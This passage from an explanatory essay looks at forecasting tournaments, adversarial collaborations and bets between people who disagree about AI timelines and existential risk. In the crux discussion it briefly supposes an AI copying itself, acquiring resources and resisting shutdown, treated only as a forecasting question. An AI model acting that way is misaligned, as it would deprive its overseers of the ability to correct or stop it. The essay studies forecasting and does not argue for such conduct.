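Individual bets involve too few people and questions to show whether one side of the debate forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute collected much more evidence in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats worked in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that helped others forecast better.

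The two groups disagreed about AI more than about anything else. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports that superforecasters expected AI to pass a demanding set of tests by 2060, while AI experts expected this by 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. The AI experts' medians are rough because only nine of them answered the question about the tests and five the question about Bostrom. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

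By 2025 the institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them were about AI benchmarks, and AI did better on all four than most forecasters had expected:

| Test | Superforecasters' probability of the result | AI experts' probability | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
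| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If these results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give 65:1 in favor of the experts, well above Ana and Ben's target of 20:1. But all four results reflect how well AI systems of the same period reason and answer questions. If they should count as a single test, the evidence favors the experts by only about 3:1. The right ratio is probably in between, and it's impossible to be more exact without knowing how each group expected the results to be correlated.

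Christiano's 8% forecast for Olympiad gold was close to the experts' figure in the table and more than three times the superforecasters'. He lost because his opponent had said 16%, but he would have won with the same forecast against a typical superforecaster.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. On clean energy, for example, experts were further off than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and energy, but this made them more accurate only in AI. Assuming that nothing would change also worked at least as well as individual forecasters' predictions,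 partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events.

The next large group of questions can be graded in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. If he does, the evidence will favor the AI experts by 9:1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09:1, because both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

### The search for questions that could close the gap

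The institute also tried to find out directly which near-term events would bring the two sides together. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which they were asked to spend eight weeks trying to understand each other. The project was mainly about risk rather than dates, and its central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

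The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued online, held moderated video calls in pairs and summarised each other's positions, mostly accurately. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics may have had little to do with even that small fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the growing attention that governments and the public were paying to AI risk.

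Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. They made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. For each crux, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

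The participants may have missed better questions, but part of the difficulty is mathematical. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction on average, because they would already have moved. A sceptic who says 0.1% must therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Likewise, Ben, at 10%, must see at most a 20% chance of evidence that would raise his estimate to Ana's 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

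The groups could also interpret the same answer differently. If an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless case that met the wording. Several answers together might reduce the disagreement more than any single answer, but the organisers didn't ask for forecasts that combined cruxes, and they expected the answers to be correlated.

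Both groups in the project thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups disagreed too little about the first milestone to have much to bet on, and a bet on the second could take centuries to settle.

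The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how typical experts would respond to evidence. It also predates most of the AI progress that has since changed people's timelines. But it does show that intelligent people can spend weeks on each other's arguments, understand them and still not be persuaded. Both groups thought one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds.

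### Why the bettors might be expected to stop

The no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982, implies that Ana and Ben should not bet if they started from the same beliefs, are both known to be rational, and have no other motive for betting, such as insurance.

Suppose Ana and Ben both originally gave the milestone a 30% chance. Ana then found private evidence that raised her probability to 50%, and Ben independently found evidence that lowered his to 10%. Ana offers to buy at 30 cents, and Ben eagerly agrees. This should worry her, because he would only want to sell if he knew something discouraging. Ben should likewise wonder why Ana wants to buy. If they told each other their probabilities, each could work out how strong the other's evidence was. Combining the evidence gives 21%, and once they both believe that, no price or stakes would make the bet attractive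 to both of them.

The theorem holds even if Ana and Ben reveal nothing except their willingness to bet. In every situation where both would accept, Ben loses whatever Ana wins. If they calculate from the same starting beliefs, their average gains across those situations must add up to zero, so they can't both expect a profit from a bet that the other is willing to accept.

When Ana and Ben keep betting, at least one of the assumptions must be false. They may want the publicity, one may be hedging, or either may think the other is careless. They may also have started from different beliefs, in which case each can know everything the other knows and still expect to win. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the assumption of identical starting beliefs as particularly problematic in real disagreements. In the adversarial collaboration, for example,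 the sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

If two people still want to bet after a thorough exchange of evidence, that therefore suggests more talking won't close the gap, though new evidence might. Kokotajlo and Erdil have discussed their disagreement at length and may still disagree in 2029, but events before then could change either one's view a lot. New evidence is likely to help the sceptics and the concerned group less, because even the answers to the best questions they found for 2030 would leave most of their disagreement in place.

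People also don't always make full use of the evidence before they bet. For example, Remmelt halved his estimate of the probability of an AI market crash eleven days after announcing his bet with Abramovitch.

### What negotiating a bet can reveal

One reply is that a bet can be useful even if nobody changes their mind when it settles, because the bettors have to find out exactly where they disagree. Caplan calls his general description of his dispute with Karnofsky "vague poetry" and then gives the literal terms. Writing such terms can change a forecast before any result is known. Christiano raised his probability of Olympiad gold from under 4% to 8% after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. He also found that silver wouldn't surprise him and that his main doubt was about the hardest problems.

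While looking for terms, Yudkowsky and Christiano also found a larger disagreement, about whether AI would transform the economy before it became uncontrollable. The Olympiad bet could not test this. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth of that kind, but the payout was a problem because Yudkowsky could win only when the end was already close.

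Academics who have worked with their opponents describe similar benefits. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant said they had learned when a collaborator's intuition held and when their own did, which is progress that a count of changed minds would miss. The participants were describing work they had chosen to do, so their accounts may be generous.

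Bettors can get more of this benefit by writing down, as Christiano did, how each result would change their wider timelines. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 70% chance by 2040 and Ben gives it 20%. She says a "yes" on their 2030 milestone would move her to 85% and a "no" to 55%. He says 56% and 16%. Their 50-point gap would shrink to 29 points after a "yes" and 39 after a "no". But if Ben says neither result would move him from 20%, a "yes" would widen the gap to 65 points. In that case they should first talk about why he thinks the milestone is irrelevant to AGI.
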